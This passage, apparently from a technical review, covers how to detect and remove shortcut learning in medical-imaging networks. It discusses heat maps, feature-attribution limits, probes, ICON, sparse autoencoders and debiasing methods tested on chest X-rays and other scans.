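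The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For networks with a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with heat maps, whether or not participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. Heat maps made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the faulty networks. Only the group that received both a warning and scores for named concepts rejected them, with a median rating of 2.

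*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some post hoc explanations may be effective against unknown shortcuts. The COVID-19 study offers limited support for that view. The researchers had no list of corners and letters to look for, but they already suspected that the networks were recognising the data source, and a failed outside test had prompted them to search. On the whole, the evidence supports using heat maps to investigate a suspicion, but gives little reason to treat an unremarkable map as a sign that a network is sound.

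### What feature scores cannot guarantee

Some of these limits are mathematical. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are complete and linear, two properties that seem desirable. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for a patient and the model's average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, each feature gets the score its curve would get alone. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

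A complete method can assign zero importance to the only feature that affects a network's score. Suppose the score depends only on the brightness of a film's corner, rising from 0 at brightness 0 to 1 at brightness 0.5, then falling back to 0 at brightness 1. For a film with corner brightness 1 and a black baseline, a complete method must give the corner an importance equal to the film's score minus the baseline's, which is 0 − 0 = 0. Yet darkening the corner to 0.9 would raise the score to 0.2.

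The opposite error is also possible. If the score rises to 1 at brightness 0.5 and stays there, a film with brightness 0.9 gets an importance of 1, even though small changes to its corner don't change the score.

The theorem extends this to networks with many features. Suppose an auditor uses a feature's score to decide whether small changes in that feature would affect the prediction. For any such rule, in the worst case over the possible networks:

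sensitivity ≤ false positive rate

No rule can guarantee better results than a coin flip. This result assumes that features take continuous values and that the network can represent curves with a few bends, which almost any deep network can. It does not apply to linear models. For small enough changes, the plain gradient gives the right answer because it measures how the output responds to such changes.

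A worst case may not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing, both at this task and at predicting which way a change in a feature would move the output. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did better on simple tables, but every method performed at about chance on images. The image result is less damaging than it sounds, because the researchers treated each pixel as a feature, and an auditor would rarely care about one pixel. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions when the features are correlated. It also has a positive result for scores given to groups of features, which are closer to what an auditor needs for a marker made of hundreds of pixels.

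Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question about the model and then running the model many times to answer it. To learn whether a network relies on a scanner marker, an auditor can erase the marker from a few hundred films and compare the scores. In the two-input network, erasing it from the healthy bedside patient's film lowers the score from 2 to 0, which shows that the network relies on the marker. This test only works if the auditor has thought of the marker, and on real films the erased area may look unlike anything in the training data.

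### Comparing maps over a whole dataset

Most of this criticism dates from 2018 to 2022 and concerns maps that people look at one by one. The theorems still hold, and some researchers have given up on the original aim. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that expert verification of a model's predictions should replace post hoc explanation, though they accept that the tools are useful for debugging. Others still use the maps but compute statistics over many images instead of inspecting each one by eye.

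Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, introduced one such method, OSCAR. It tests whether a network relies on a recorded attribute, such as sex, by comparing three networks:

- the network under test, which predicts the disease
- an attribute network, which predicts the patient's sex from the same kind of image
- a reference network, which predicts the disease after training on data where sex and disease are unrelated

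The auditor computes a heat map from each network for every test image, divides the maps into regions and ranks the regions from most to least important. Each network's profile is the set of median ranks of its regions across all the images. If the tested network uses sex as a shortcut, its profile should resemble that of the attribute network.

Some resemblance is innocent, because both networks may respond to the lungs. OSCAR therefore removes whatever the reference network can explain. With r for the correlation between two profiles, and T, A and R for the tested, attribute and reference networks, the result is a partial correlation:

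(r_TA − r_TR × r_AR) / √((1 − r_TR²)(1 − r_AR²))

Suppose both r_TR and r_AR are 0.5. If r_TA is 0.25, the partial correlation is 0, and the reference network accounts for all of the resemblance. If r_TA is 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.73, and the two networks share something that the reference network does not.

The main medical test used CheXpert chest X-rays to diagnose pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs. The biased training set had 4,975 women with fluid and 4,975 men without, but only 25 women without fluid and 25 men with it. The partial correlation was between 0.90 and 0.92 for ResNet-50 and between 0.76 and 0.80 for a second design. As the researchers added more women without fluid and men with it, the correlation fell towards zero and accuracy rose in the worst-served group. In a similar test using brain scans and Alzheimer's disease, the partial correlation was 0.89.

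OSCAR thus replaces a viewer's impression of a heat map with a number that rises and falls with a known bias. Its p-values make the number look more certain than it is, because they come from shuffling the regions as if each were independent, when neighbouring regions of an enlarged Grad-CAM map take their values from the same few cells. The method also needs training data with the attribute recorded, which a hospital buying a finished product may not have. It can only test attributes that somebody has proposed, so it would miss a tag that nobody suspected. Auditing the dataset with G-AUDIT could supply candidates to test.

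### Several patterns behind one attribute

A median over the whole dataset can hide a shortcut that appears in different places in different patients. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (August 2026), Achara, Manickam and colleagues therefore made the three-way comparison separately for each image. Each image gets a shortcut map, showing where the tested network agrees with the attribute network beyond what the reference explains, and a task map, showing where it agrees with the reference beyond what the attribute explains. An algorithm then finds a small number of recurring patterns, eight in the main experiments, and describes each image as a mixture of them.

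On chest X-rays, the shortcut patterns were concentrated around the breast shadow and below the lungs, while the task patterns highlighted the lungs. The ten films that best matched a pattern could all come from women or all from men. The patterns also helped to find mistakes. The researchers estimated each pattern's error rate on half of the test images and used these rates to rank the other half. The top 20% of the ranked images contained substantially more than 20% of the errors, which could save a radiologist time when reviewing failures.

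To check whether the maps mattered to the predictions, the researchers hid an eighth of each image. For a transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as patches, hiding the regions in the task patterns lowered accuracy on chest X-rays by 11.3 points, compared with 6.5 points for random regions. Hiding the regions in the shortcut patterns raised accuracy by 1.1 points and narrowed the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served groups by 7.3 points. When the researchers used each X-ray's own shortcut map instead of the shared patterns, accuracy fell by 2.9 points and the gap widened, so the benefit depends on pooling many images.

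A bright region on these maps can mean either that both networks ranked it unusually high or that both ranked it unusually low, so Achara and colleagues warn against treating brightness as a direct measure of importance. The method finds several patterns, but only for one attribute at a time, so an auditor who suspects bias related to both sex and scanner has to run it twice.

### Why a map suits a marker better than a demographic signal

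A heat map shows where in an image the evidence for a prediction lies. If the evidence is a scanner marker, a viewer can see that one corner of the map is bright, check that corner of the image and find the marker. A heat map is much less informative when the evidence is spread across the whole image.

Suppose a marker covers 20 by 20 pixels of a 224 by 224 film, and that films from another hospital are very slightly brighter in every pixel. If both differences change the score by the same amount, each of the marker's 400 pixels accounts for 0.25% of the change it causes, while each of the film's 50,176 pixels accounts for only about 0.002% of the change caused by brightness, or about 125 times less. A heat map would show the marker as a bright spot, but it would spread the effect of brightness so faintly and evenly across the film that a viewer could easily take it for noise.

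Real datasets contain such shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that in COVIDx, an early public collection, COVID-19 X-rays differed from the others in sharpness and contrast. It found no such difference in three collections curated by medical professionals. In the tests with altered X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues found that no type of heat map reliably revealed a blurred background, even when the auditor knew to look for it.

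Demographic signals are often spread out too and can overlap with signs of disease. Breast tissue casts a faint shadow across much of a chest film, including parts of the lungs, so a bright lung on a heat map could mean that the network detected fluid, the patient's sex or both. Achara and colleagues compared chest films with photographs of faces, where a network had learned to use gender to predict hair colour. The shortcut on the faces was concentrated in the lower part of the image, and weakening the network's response there raised ResNet-50's accuracy in the group it classified least accurately from 21% to 75%. On the chest films, the shortcut was diffuse, and the same method raised that accuracy only from 26% to 30%.

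An auditor who suspects a difference in contrast can't mask it, but can adjust the contrast of whole films and see whether the predictions change. Auditors can't make a similar edit for race, because information about it is spread across X-rays in a form that radiologists can't see.

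## Looking inside the network for hospital, scanner and patient group

A network can learn to tell a patient's race from a medical image, which radiologists widely believe they can't do themselves. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, and it stayed high on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. *Reading Race* (2021), an early version of the study, reports a network that could predict race even from single CT slices, with an AUC of 0.80 on slices from an outside hospital and 0.87 on whole scans.

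A diagnostic network could therefore use race as a shortcut even if nobody gives it the patient's race. Auditors examine the network's internal values to find out whether it does, but those values can contain information that doesn't affect the diagnosis.

### Explanations that fell short

Gichoya and colleagues looked for an ordinary explanation. The racial groups in the data might have differed in weight, breast density or disease, and the networks might have recognised those differences. To test this, the researchers tried to predict race from such information without the image:

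| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels, MIMIC-CXR | 0.54 to 0.61 |
| Disease labels, CheXpert | 0.52 to 0.57 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | up to 0.65 |

The image networks did much better than any of these. They also worked within groups of patients of similar body-mass index (0.92 to 0.99) and on films that showed no disease (0.949 for Black patients). Removing bone-density information left the AUC for Black patients at 0.960 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.945 on CheXpert.

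The researchers then degraded the images. A high-pass filter keeps fine texture and removes broad areas of light and dark, and a low-pass filter does the opposite. Networks still recognised race on high-pass images in which a person could no longer make out any anatomy, and on low-pass images until the blurring became severe. The AUC was above 0.95 on images of 160 by 160 pixels or more, and better than chance even at 4 by 4 pixels.

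Cropping did not locate the information either. The researchers divided each film into nine squares and found that removing any one of them made little difference. In most cases, a single square was almost as good as the whole film. Networks did best on the complete film, worse on films without the lungs, and worst on the lungs alone. When the researchers covered the regions that heat maps had marked as important, the AUC fell but stayed at or above 0.67.

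Gichoya and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the networks do not rely on proxies for race. Their experiments support a narrower claim, that none of the proxies tested is enough by itself. They accept in their discussion that a combination of these and other features could be partly responsible.

### Image settings as a partial cause

Later work has looked at how hospital staff take and process the images. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) asked whether the information about race lies in the shades of grey instead of the anatomy. A histogram records how many pixels have each shade but not where they are. Sutariya and Petersen (2026) reported in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* that the histogram alone was enough to identify race. This is consistent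 with differences in exposure or processing, although body tissue also affects how bright an image is.

Sutariya and Petersen also cite a 2024 study by Lotter, which found that view position, the direction of the X-ray beam, contributes substantially to race recognition. Staff usually X-ray a standing patient from behind and a bedridden patient from the front, so view position can differ between racial groups if one group is more often too ill to stand.

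Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, go further and attribute race recognition to acquisition settings instead of anatomy, but their evidence is weak. They used language models to propose differences between two sets of X-rays and another model to rank the proposals. On their own benchmark of 57 pairs of image sets with known differences, the top-ranked proposal was right only 47% of the time.

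Gichoya and colleagues found that models could still recognize patients' race when all the images came from a single machine or a single hospital. Differences between machines or hospitals therefore can't be the whole explanation, but staff can use different view positions and exposures on the same machine. Acquisition settings are probably one of several causes.

### Encoding without use

The networks in the 2022 study learned to predict race because the researchers trained them to. A network trained to diagnose disease might discard information about race, or keep it without using it. A network encodes an attribute if someone can recover the attribute from its internal values with better than chance accuracy, and uses the attribute if it changes the network's predictions.

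The two-input scanner network shows the difference. Suppose a second network has the same units, h1 and h2, and the same cut-off of 1.5, but adds the units with equal weights.

| Patch | Marker | h1 | h2 | h1 − h2 | First network: 2h1 + h2 | Second network: h1 + h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (no) | 0 (no) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 (yes) | 2 (yes) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 (yes) | 1 (no) |
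| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 (yes) | 2 (yes) |

The difference h1 − h2 is above 0.5 exactly when the marker is present, so both networks encode the marker perfectly. But only the first network flags a healthy patient because of the marker, since the second network's decisions depend on the patch alone.

Diagnostic networks seem to encode race much more weakly than networks trained to recognise it. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to detect disease on frontal chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, then froze it and trained a classifier to predict race from its internal values. The classifier's AUC was 0.64 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.62 on CheXpert. They used several practices that earlier research had found to reduce bias, including leaving out side views and randomly rotating and flipping the training images, so a network trained less carefully might encode race more strongly.

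Cropping each chest X-ray to a box around the lungs reduced the encoding of race on CheXpert but not on MIMIC-CXR. On CheXpert, the race AUC fell from 0.623 to 0.593, while the diagnostic AUC barely changed, from 0.742 to 0.738. On MIMIC-CXR, the race AUC was 0.639 without cropping and 0.641 with it. Blacking out everything outside the lungs lowered the race AUC on CheXpert further, to 0.566, but also lowered the diagnostic AUC to 0.696.

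Large pretrained networks may encode more about patient groups than networks trained for a single disease. According to a press release from RSNA, the North American radiology society, Ben Glocker's team studied a model pretrained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays. When the team tested it on 127,118 other X-rays, the features related to disease detection differed significantly by sex and race. Sutariya and Petersen add that the racial differences were small after the team accounted for confounding factors, though larger than in a network trained for a single disease.

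They also report that single-disease networks encoded race about as strongly as a network trained only on everyday photographs. The photograph network never learned to diagnose anything, so it can't have learned race as a shortcut to a diagnosis. The similarity suggests that much of the encoding in the diagnostic networks was incidental.

### Linear probes and concept activation vectors

A linear probe is the usual test for encoding. The auditor freezes the trained network, runs images with a recorded attribute through it and saves the values h₁, h₂ and so on from one layer. She then fits a linear model that predicts the attribute from those values:

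predicted attribute = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Finally, she measures how well the model predicts the attribute on images she did not use to fit it. In the scanner networks, h1 − h2 is such a probe, with weights 1 and −1.

A probe's result means little without a comparison. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, used a probe to predict patients' ages from the internal features of a network that detects pleural effusion. The probe's average error was 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age for everyone and 6.4 years for a network trained directly to predict age. The effusion network therefore encoded age, but the probe achieved only about a quarter of the directly trained network's improvement over guessing.

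The auditor can use a similar linear model to measure how the network's score responds to an attribute, or concept. She collects images with and without the concept and fits a linear classifier that separates the network's internal values for the two sets. The classifier's weights define a direction towards the concept, called the concept activation vector. She then moves the internal values a small step in that direction and calculates how steeply the score rises. In a deep network the slope can vary from image to image, so a common summary is the share of images for which it is positive.

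For the scanner marker, the direction is +1 for h1 and −1 for h2. A full step along it changes the first network's score by 2 − 1 = 1 and the second network's by 1 − 1 = 0, so the method correctly shows that only the first network responds to the marker.

### False alarms from correlated attributes

The direction depends on the images that the auditor collects. Suppose every film with the marker also has the patch, and no other film does. The internal values are then (2, 0) for films with the marker and (0, 0) for the rest, and the direction that separates them is +1 for h1. This direction describes the marker and the patch together, and a step along it raises the second network's score by 1. The auditor would conclude that this network responds to the marker, although its decisions do not depend on the marker.

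Probes have the same weakness. If patients on low incomes are more often ill, a probe can predict income from signs of illness alone, which is why G-AUDIT usually tests diseased and healthy patients separately. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *ICON decomposition* that both methods fail because they examine one concept at a time and ignore its correlations with the diagnosis and with other concepts.

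In simulations, they generated images from a known set of causes and tested several methods on irrelevant concepts that were correlated with real causes to varying degrees. When that correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that a linear probe assigned to the irrelevant concepts increased 8- to 12-fold.

### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

Rane and colleagues' own method, ICON, considers all the recorded concepts together with the outcome that the network predicts. It divides the variance of a layer's values into shares:

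share of concept 1 + share of concept 2 + … + share of the outcome + unexplained share = 1

ICON uses partial least squares to find a weighted mix of the concepts and a weighted mix of the layer's values that vary together as much as possible. It subtracts what this pair accounts for and searches again, until a new pair adds less than 1%. It then divides each pair's variance among the concepts, starting with the one with the largest weight. That concept gets all the variance it can explain, and each later one gets only what remains.

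Suppose a layer's values depend only on the patient's sex, and income has a correlation of 0.5 with sex. Income alone would explain 0.5² = 25% of the variance. ICON starts with sex, which explains all the variance, so it attributes none to income.

This order is a convention chosen to reduce false alarms. If a network used both sex and income, ICON would attribute some of income's share to sex. This matters to auditors who worry more about missing a shortcut than about a false alarm.

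Rane and colleagues tested ICON on medical images by inserting the outline of a microscope lens into photographs from the ISIC 2019 skin collection. They trained ten networks, varying the share of melanoma images with the lens from 0% to 90%. As that share rose, ICON's measure of the lens's importance at the output rose from about 0% to 43%.

The harder test used the clean network, which had never seen the lens during training. The researchers audited it on nine sets of images in which the correlation between lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. In the network's last two layers, ICON gave the lens less than 1% importance on every set, while the linear probe gave it up to 12%. The researchers also audited a network that had learned the lens. For this test, they inserted a timestamp that correlated with the lens in the audit images but was absent from all the training data. ICON again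 gave the timestamp less than 1% importance, while the importance given by one version of the concept activation vector ranged from 0.5% to 11% across audit sets.

Comparing layers helps to show whether a network uses a feature or only encodes it. The lens was visible in the audit images, so the early layers of both a clean network and one that had learned the shortcut encoded it. The clean network filtered it out several layers before the output, but in the other network it remained prominent up to the prediction.

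Rane and colleagues then applied ICON to a network that predicts binge drinking from brain scans of middle-aged and older people. The network was 60.0% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Sex explained more of the network's output than any other concept, and binge drinking explained almost nothing more once ICON had accounted for sex. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and binge drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. The balanced data were a subsample, so having fewer scans may explain part of the fall, but the result is consistent with a network that mostly recognised sex.

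A linear probe of the same network also ranked sex highly, along with body-mass index and other health-related concepts, so an auditor could not have told from the probe whether the network had learned a real sign of binge drinking. The probe and ICON differed more sharply on a network that predicts age from brain scans. Among the concepts other than age, the probe ranked employment status first and sex second, while ICON gave both almost no importance. In a separate statistical test that accounted for age and the other leading concepts, the network's predictions did not depend significantly on employment status or sex.

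ICON needs only a few hundred labelled images, but it can't find a concept that nobody recorded. In the brain-age network, it left about 22% of the output's variance unexplained, which could be because a concept was missing or because the network encodes one nonlinearly. ICON also only observes the network, so Rane and colleagues recommend confirming its results with targeted tests.

### Changing the encoding and watching the errors

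In shortcut testing, a more direct method, Brown and colleagues change how strongly a network encodes an attribute and check whether the fairness gap changes too.

The researchers gave the network two outputs, one for the disease and one for the patient's age, which share all the earlier layers. Training normally adjusts those layers to improve both predictions, but the researchers multiplied the age output's adjustments to the shared layers by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the layers encode age more strongly, while a negative factor reverses the adjustments so that training removes information about age. The researchers trained five networks for each of 25 factors, 125 in all.

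For each network, they measured the encoding of age with a linear probe and the fairness gap with a quantity called separation. They fitted one curve to the network's sensitivity by age and another to its false positive rate by age:

log odds of a flag = constant + s × age

Separation is the average absolute value of the two slopes s, so a separation of 0 means that neither rate changes with age. A slope of 0.01 changes the odds by about 10.5% per decade of life. If networks with stronger encoding also tend to have larger separation, the training setup produces a shortcut. The test left out networks with an AUC below 0.8.

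The researchers tried this on chest X-rays from the NIH, where patients with effusion were on average three years older than those without. The age probe's error grows as encoding weakens, so a negative correlation between its error and separation indicates a shortcut:

| Training data for effusion | Correlation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.224 | weak shortcut |
| Biased, with an 11-year age difference | −0.668 | strong shortcut |
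| Balanced by age | 0.116 | none detected |

The same experiment provides the clearest evidence that how well a network encodes an attribute does not show how much the network uses it. Brown and colleagues compared networks that encoded age about equally well, with probe errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years. Average separation was 0.0016 for networks trained on the balanced data and 0.0384, or 24 times as much, for those trained on the biased data. A correlation between encoding and fairness gaps across models, such as the one covered in MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, is therefore a reason to test for a shortcut but not proof of one.

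Shortcut testing also found that networks that diagnose an enlarged heart on CheXpert chest X-rays used race as a shortcut. Networks that encoded race more strongly had larger fairness gaps (a correlation of 0.469, positive because this probe's score rises as encoding gets stronger). Some of the fairer networks were as accurate as the original.

A skin-condition network encoded age strongly, and its performance on acne varied considerably with age. Acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. Yet changing the age encoding had no significant effect on the performance gap. Brown and colleagues suggest other possible causes, such as acne looking different in older people or errors in the labels. However, the correlation of −0.177 was not much weaker than the −0.224 found for effusion, so the result is better read as inconclusive than as evidence that age played no part.

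An auditor needs the training data and the means to train many networks to run this test, so a hospital can't run it on a finished product. The result describes the training setup as a whole and does not measure how much any one network relies on the attribute.

### Why a fair network may encode a group

Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, argue against requiring that demographic information be removed from a model's encoding, though removing it might seem the safest way to prevent shortcuts.

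Suppose 26% of group A and 14% of group B have a disease. A perfect network flags exactly those patients, so its output alone gives some information about a patient's group. If the network's internal values had the same distribution in both groups, it would have to flag the same share of each. If it flagged 20% of each, it would miss the disease in at least 6% of all patients in A and falsely flag at least 6% of those in B. Whatever share it flagged, the error rates in the two groups would add up to at least 12 percentage points, the difference in disease rates.

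A weaker requirement is that the internal values have the same distribution among sick patients in both groups, and likewise among healthy ones. This allows for different disease rates but is still a problem if the illness differs between the groups. If patients in B reach hospital later, with larger tumours, the network would have to represent a large tumour in B the same way as a smaller one in A. Two patients with identical tumours could then get different scores because of their group.

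Petersen and colleagues also point out that whether a network meets the requirement depends on the dataset. The internal values could have the same distribution in both groups at one hospital but different distributions at another with a different mix of patients. They conclude that removing demographic information is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness, and that developers should measure performance in each group instead.

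Their argument against a general ban on encoding is convincing, but it doesn't show that any particular case of encoding is harmless. They accept that a network can discriminate against a group it encodes.

### Finding features without labels

Probes, concept activation vectors, ICON and shortcut testing all require someone to name and record the attribute first. A sparse autoencoder produces a list of features from the network's internal values alone, and people then try to name those features.

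The autoencoder is a second, smaller network. Its encoder turns the values x from one layer into a longer list of features z, most of which should be zero for any one image. Its decoder then rebuilds the original values from those features. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, use the basic form:

z = ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c)
rebuilt x = W₂z + b
loss = (squared difference between x and rebuilt x) + λ × (sum of the features in z)

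W₁, W₂, b and c are learned parameters. The penalty λ encourages the autoencoder to use few features.

The network in the earlier example stores two rare features in one number, h = f1 − f2. An autoencoder can separate them with z1 = ReLU(h) and z2 = ReLU(−h), and rebuild h as z1 − z2. If only the first feature is present, h is 1 and the autoencoder sets z1 to 1 and z2 to 0, with a penalty of λ. The values 6 and 5 would rebuild h equally well but with a penalty of 11λ, so training favours the smaller values. If both features are present, h is 0 and the autoencoder detects neither, because the network itself has lost the information.

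Renzulli and colleagues applied this to MedCLIP, a network trained on chest X-rays and their reports. They turned its 512 internal values into 8,192 features, of which about 16 were active for a typical X-ray. The values rebuilt from these features kept 98% of the original variance. Another model, MedGemma, named each feature based on the X-rays that activated it most, then judged which X-rays in a balanced set matched the name. Guessing would give a score of 50%. MedGemma scored above 70% for 21 features with different names, compared with two of MedCLIP's original values.

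One of the 21 features represented a severe collapsed lung "with significant subcutaneous emphysema and multiple lines/tubes in place". An auditor looking for the chest drain shortcut would want separate features for the collapsed lung and the tubes.

The largest of the recent medical studies is *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, in which Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) used 909,873 CT and MRI images. Their sparse autoencoder limits the number of active features directly instead of using a sparsity penalty. With ten features, they recovered 87.8% of the AUC that BiomedParse, a medical image network, achieved with all 1,536 of its values. They recovered 82.4% for DINOv3, a general-purpose network.

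These percentages make the recovery look better than it was, because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. BiomedParse's full AUC was 0.907, and 87.8% of that is about 0.80, so the ten features recovered about 73% of the improvement over guessing. The tasks also involved recognising anatomy, and the dataset excluded images showing disease.

Pathologists have a related problem with scanners. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, trained an autoencoder on prostate tissue images from two scanners and used a linear classifier to find the features that best distinguished the scanners. They set these features to zero and trained a model on the rest to predict whether the cancer would return. With 3,500 of the 3,840 features removed, the model had an average AUC of 0.622 on four unfamiliar tissue preparations, compared with 0.614 for a model that used the original network's values.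 On unusually thin slices, however, it did worse, with 0.586 compared with 0.605. Such a small average improvement after removing 91% of the features is weak evidence that the method isolates the scanner's effect.

### Missing and unstable features

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), raises doubts about whether the features an autoencoder finds are complete. The survey covers language models, but the problems it describes could also affect medical networks. An autoencoder can split one concept across several features, or a specific feature can take over part of a broader one. A feature for female patients might then be inactive on films where a more specific feature, such as one for breast implants, is active. If an auditor deleted only the general feature, the patient's sex could still be read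 from the network on those films.

Rebuilding a network's internal values accurately doesn't show that an autoencoder has found all the network's features. The 2% of variance that Renzulli and colleagues' autoencoder lost could include a rare scanner marker, and 30% of its features were inactive. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment with 128 known features in which one method recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 at a time, but only 23.4% when it could use 50. In a real network, the true features aren't known, so recovery can't be checked this way.

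Features can also change when researchers retrain the autoencoder, so the survey treats their recurrence across runs as something to test. Some interpretability measures gave similar scores for trained language models and for models with random parameters. Wesp and colleagues got a more reassuring result from the same comparison on medical images. Their features for a network with random parameters scored well below those for BiomedParse and DINOv3 on anatomical tasks.

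None of these medical studies used an autoencoder to find or remove a demographic shortcut. Witte and colleagues removed scanner features, and Renzulli and colleagues cite earlier work that uncovered dataset biases in melanoma networks. Wesp and colleagues report that some of their features capture demographics. However, the model that named the features also received the patients' demographic data, so a name that mentions age or sex may come from those data instead of the image.

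Even a correctly named feature may play no part in the diagnosis. To test whether it does, an auditor can change the feature and run the rest of the network again. Replacing the layer's values with the rebuilt ones would also introduce the autoencoder's errors, so Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that leaves those errors out of the comparison:

new internal values = old internal values + W₂ × (changed features − original features)

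If editing the feature changes the diagnosis, the feature can influence it. But the edit may produce internal values that no real image would. The survey describes an edit that changed a language model's answer through a route the model did not normally use.

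## Removing a learned shortcut and retesting at another hospital

A developer who finds that a network relies on a shortcut can adjust its decision threshold, training data or loss function. Each change can narrow the fairness gap on patients like those in the training data, but the gap may reopen at another hospital.

### Thresholds before retraining

The easiest remedy is to adjust the decision threshold and leave the network as it is. Where one group's scores are lower overall, as Lotfinia and colleagues found for race on chest X-rays, a lower threshold for that group restores its sensitivity. The researchers suggest examining each group's threshold before retraining, though they did not test a remedy. They cite work by Lotter, who narrowed a gap in underdiagnosis between race groups by setting a separate threshold for each X-ray view. To apply those thresholds, staff need to know the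 direction of the beam but not the patient's race.

If a network gives healthy patients with a scanner marker higher scores than sick patients without one, changing the decision threshold won't correct the ranking, so the developer has to retrain the network.

### What retraining can change

Rebalancing aims to remove a shortcut by changing the training data. Suppose 1,000 training films show 475 men with fluid around the lungs, 475 women without it, 25 women with it and 25 men without it. A network could reach 95% accuracy by predicting the disease from the patient's sex. If the developer uses each of the 50 rare films 19 times as often, all four groups carry equal weight and sex no longer predicts the label. But the network still sees only 25 different women with fluid, so it may memorise their films instead of learning to recognise the disease.

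Group distributionally robust optimisation, or GroupDRO, changes the objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all patients. GroupDRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over the parameters: maximum over groups g of (average loss in group g)

Suppose the average loss is 0.2 for 900 patients in group A and 0.6 for 100 patients in group B, which makes the overall average 0.24. A change that brought these losses to 0.3 and 0.4 would raise the overall average to 0.31, so ordinary training would not favor it. GroupDRO would, because the highest group loss falls from 0.6 to 0.4, even though group A's loss rises.

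Adversarial training tries to remove information about the group from the network's internal values. The network gets a second output that learns to predict the patient's sex, while the shared layers learn to make that prediction fail:

loss for the shared layers = error in the diagnosis − λ × error in predicting sex

To hide the patient's sex from the shared layers, the software reverses the sign of the adjustments coming from the output that predicts sex before they reach those layers. Brown and colleagues did the same in shortcut testing. A variant called conditional adversarial training hides sex separately among sick patients and among healthy ones, which allows for different disease rates in men and women.

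Feature separation keeps the information about sex but moves it away from the diagnosis. The network splits its internal values into one set, z1, that predicts the disease and another, z2, that predicts sex. Training penalises any statistical dependence between the two sets:

loss = average error of the two predictions + λ × dependence between z1 and z2

### A test with the shortcut reversed

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens compared most of these remedies on CheXpert X-rays. As in the example of 1,000 films, a patient's sex matched the presence or absence of fluid in 95% of the training images. They then tested the networks on images with the pattern reversed, so a network relying on sex would do badly. They also measured how accurately a simple classifier could recover sex from the values the networks used for the diagnosis,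 compared with the 50% accuracy expected from guessing.

| Training method | AUC, original test images | AUC, reversed pattern | Accuracy in recovering sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Adversarial with rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 61% |
| Separation by distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Separation by distance correlation, with rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
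| Separation by mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

Rebalancing alone produced nearly all of the improvement in AUC. Sex was still partly recoverable from the network afterwards, which fits the earlier evidence that a network can encode an attribute without relying on it much.

Müller and Berens conclude that the best method combines rebalancing with distance correlation, a measure of dependence that is zero only when the values are independent. On the chest X-rays, the combination's advantage over rebalancing alone was smaller than the variation between runs. The advantage was clearer on retinal scans with an artificial noise pattern, where the combination reached an AUC of 0.98 on reversed data, compared with 0.90 for rebalancing alone and 0.74 for ordinary training.

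Separating z1 from z2 using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) worked badly, with an AUC of 0.49 on the reversed X-rays. MMD measures how much two distributions differ, and the researchers used the MMD between z1 and z2 as a penalty. A low penalty does not show that z1 and z2 are independent, because their distributions would also be identical if one were a copy of the other.

Newer separation methods add more terms to the loss. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) reports a 10.9% gap in error rates for its full method. The gap rose to 17.7% without the term that reduces the correlation between disease and demographic features, and to 14.3% without the term that aligns the groups' disease features.

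### Closing the gap on the home data

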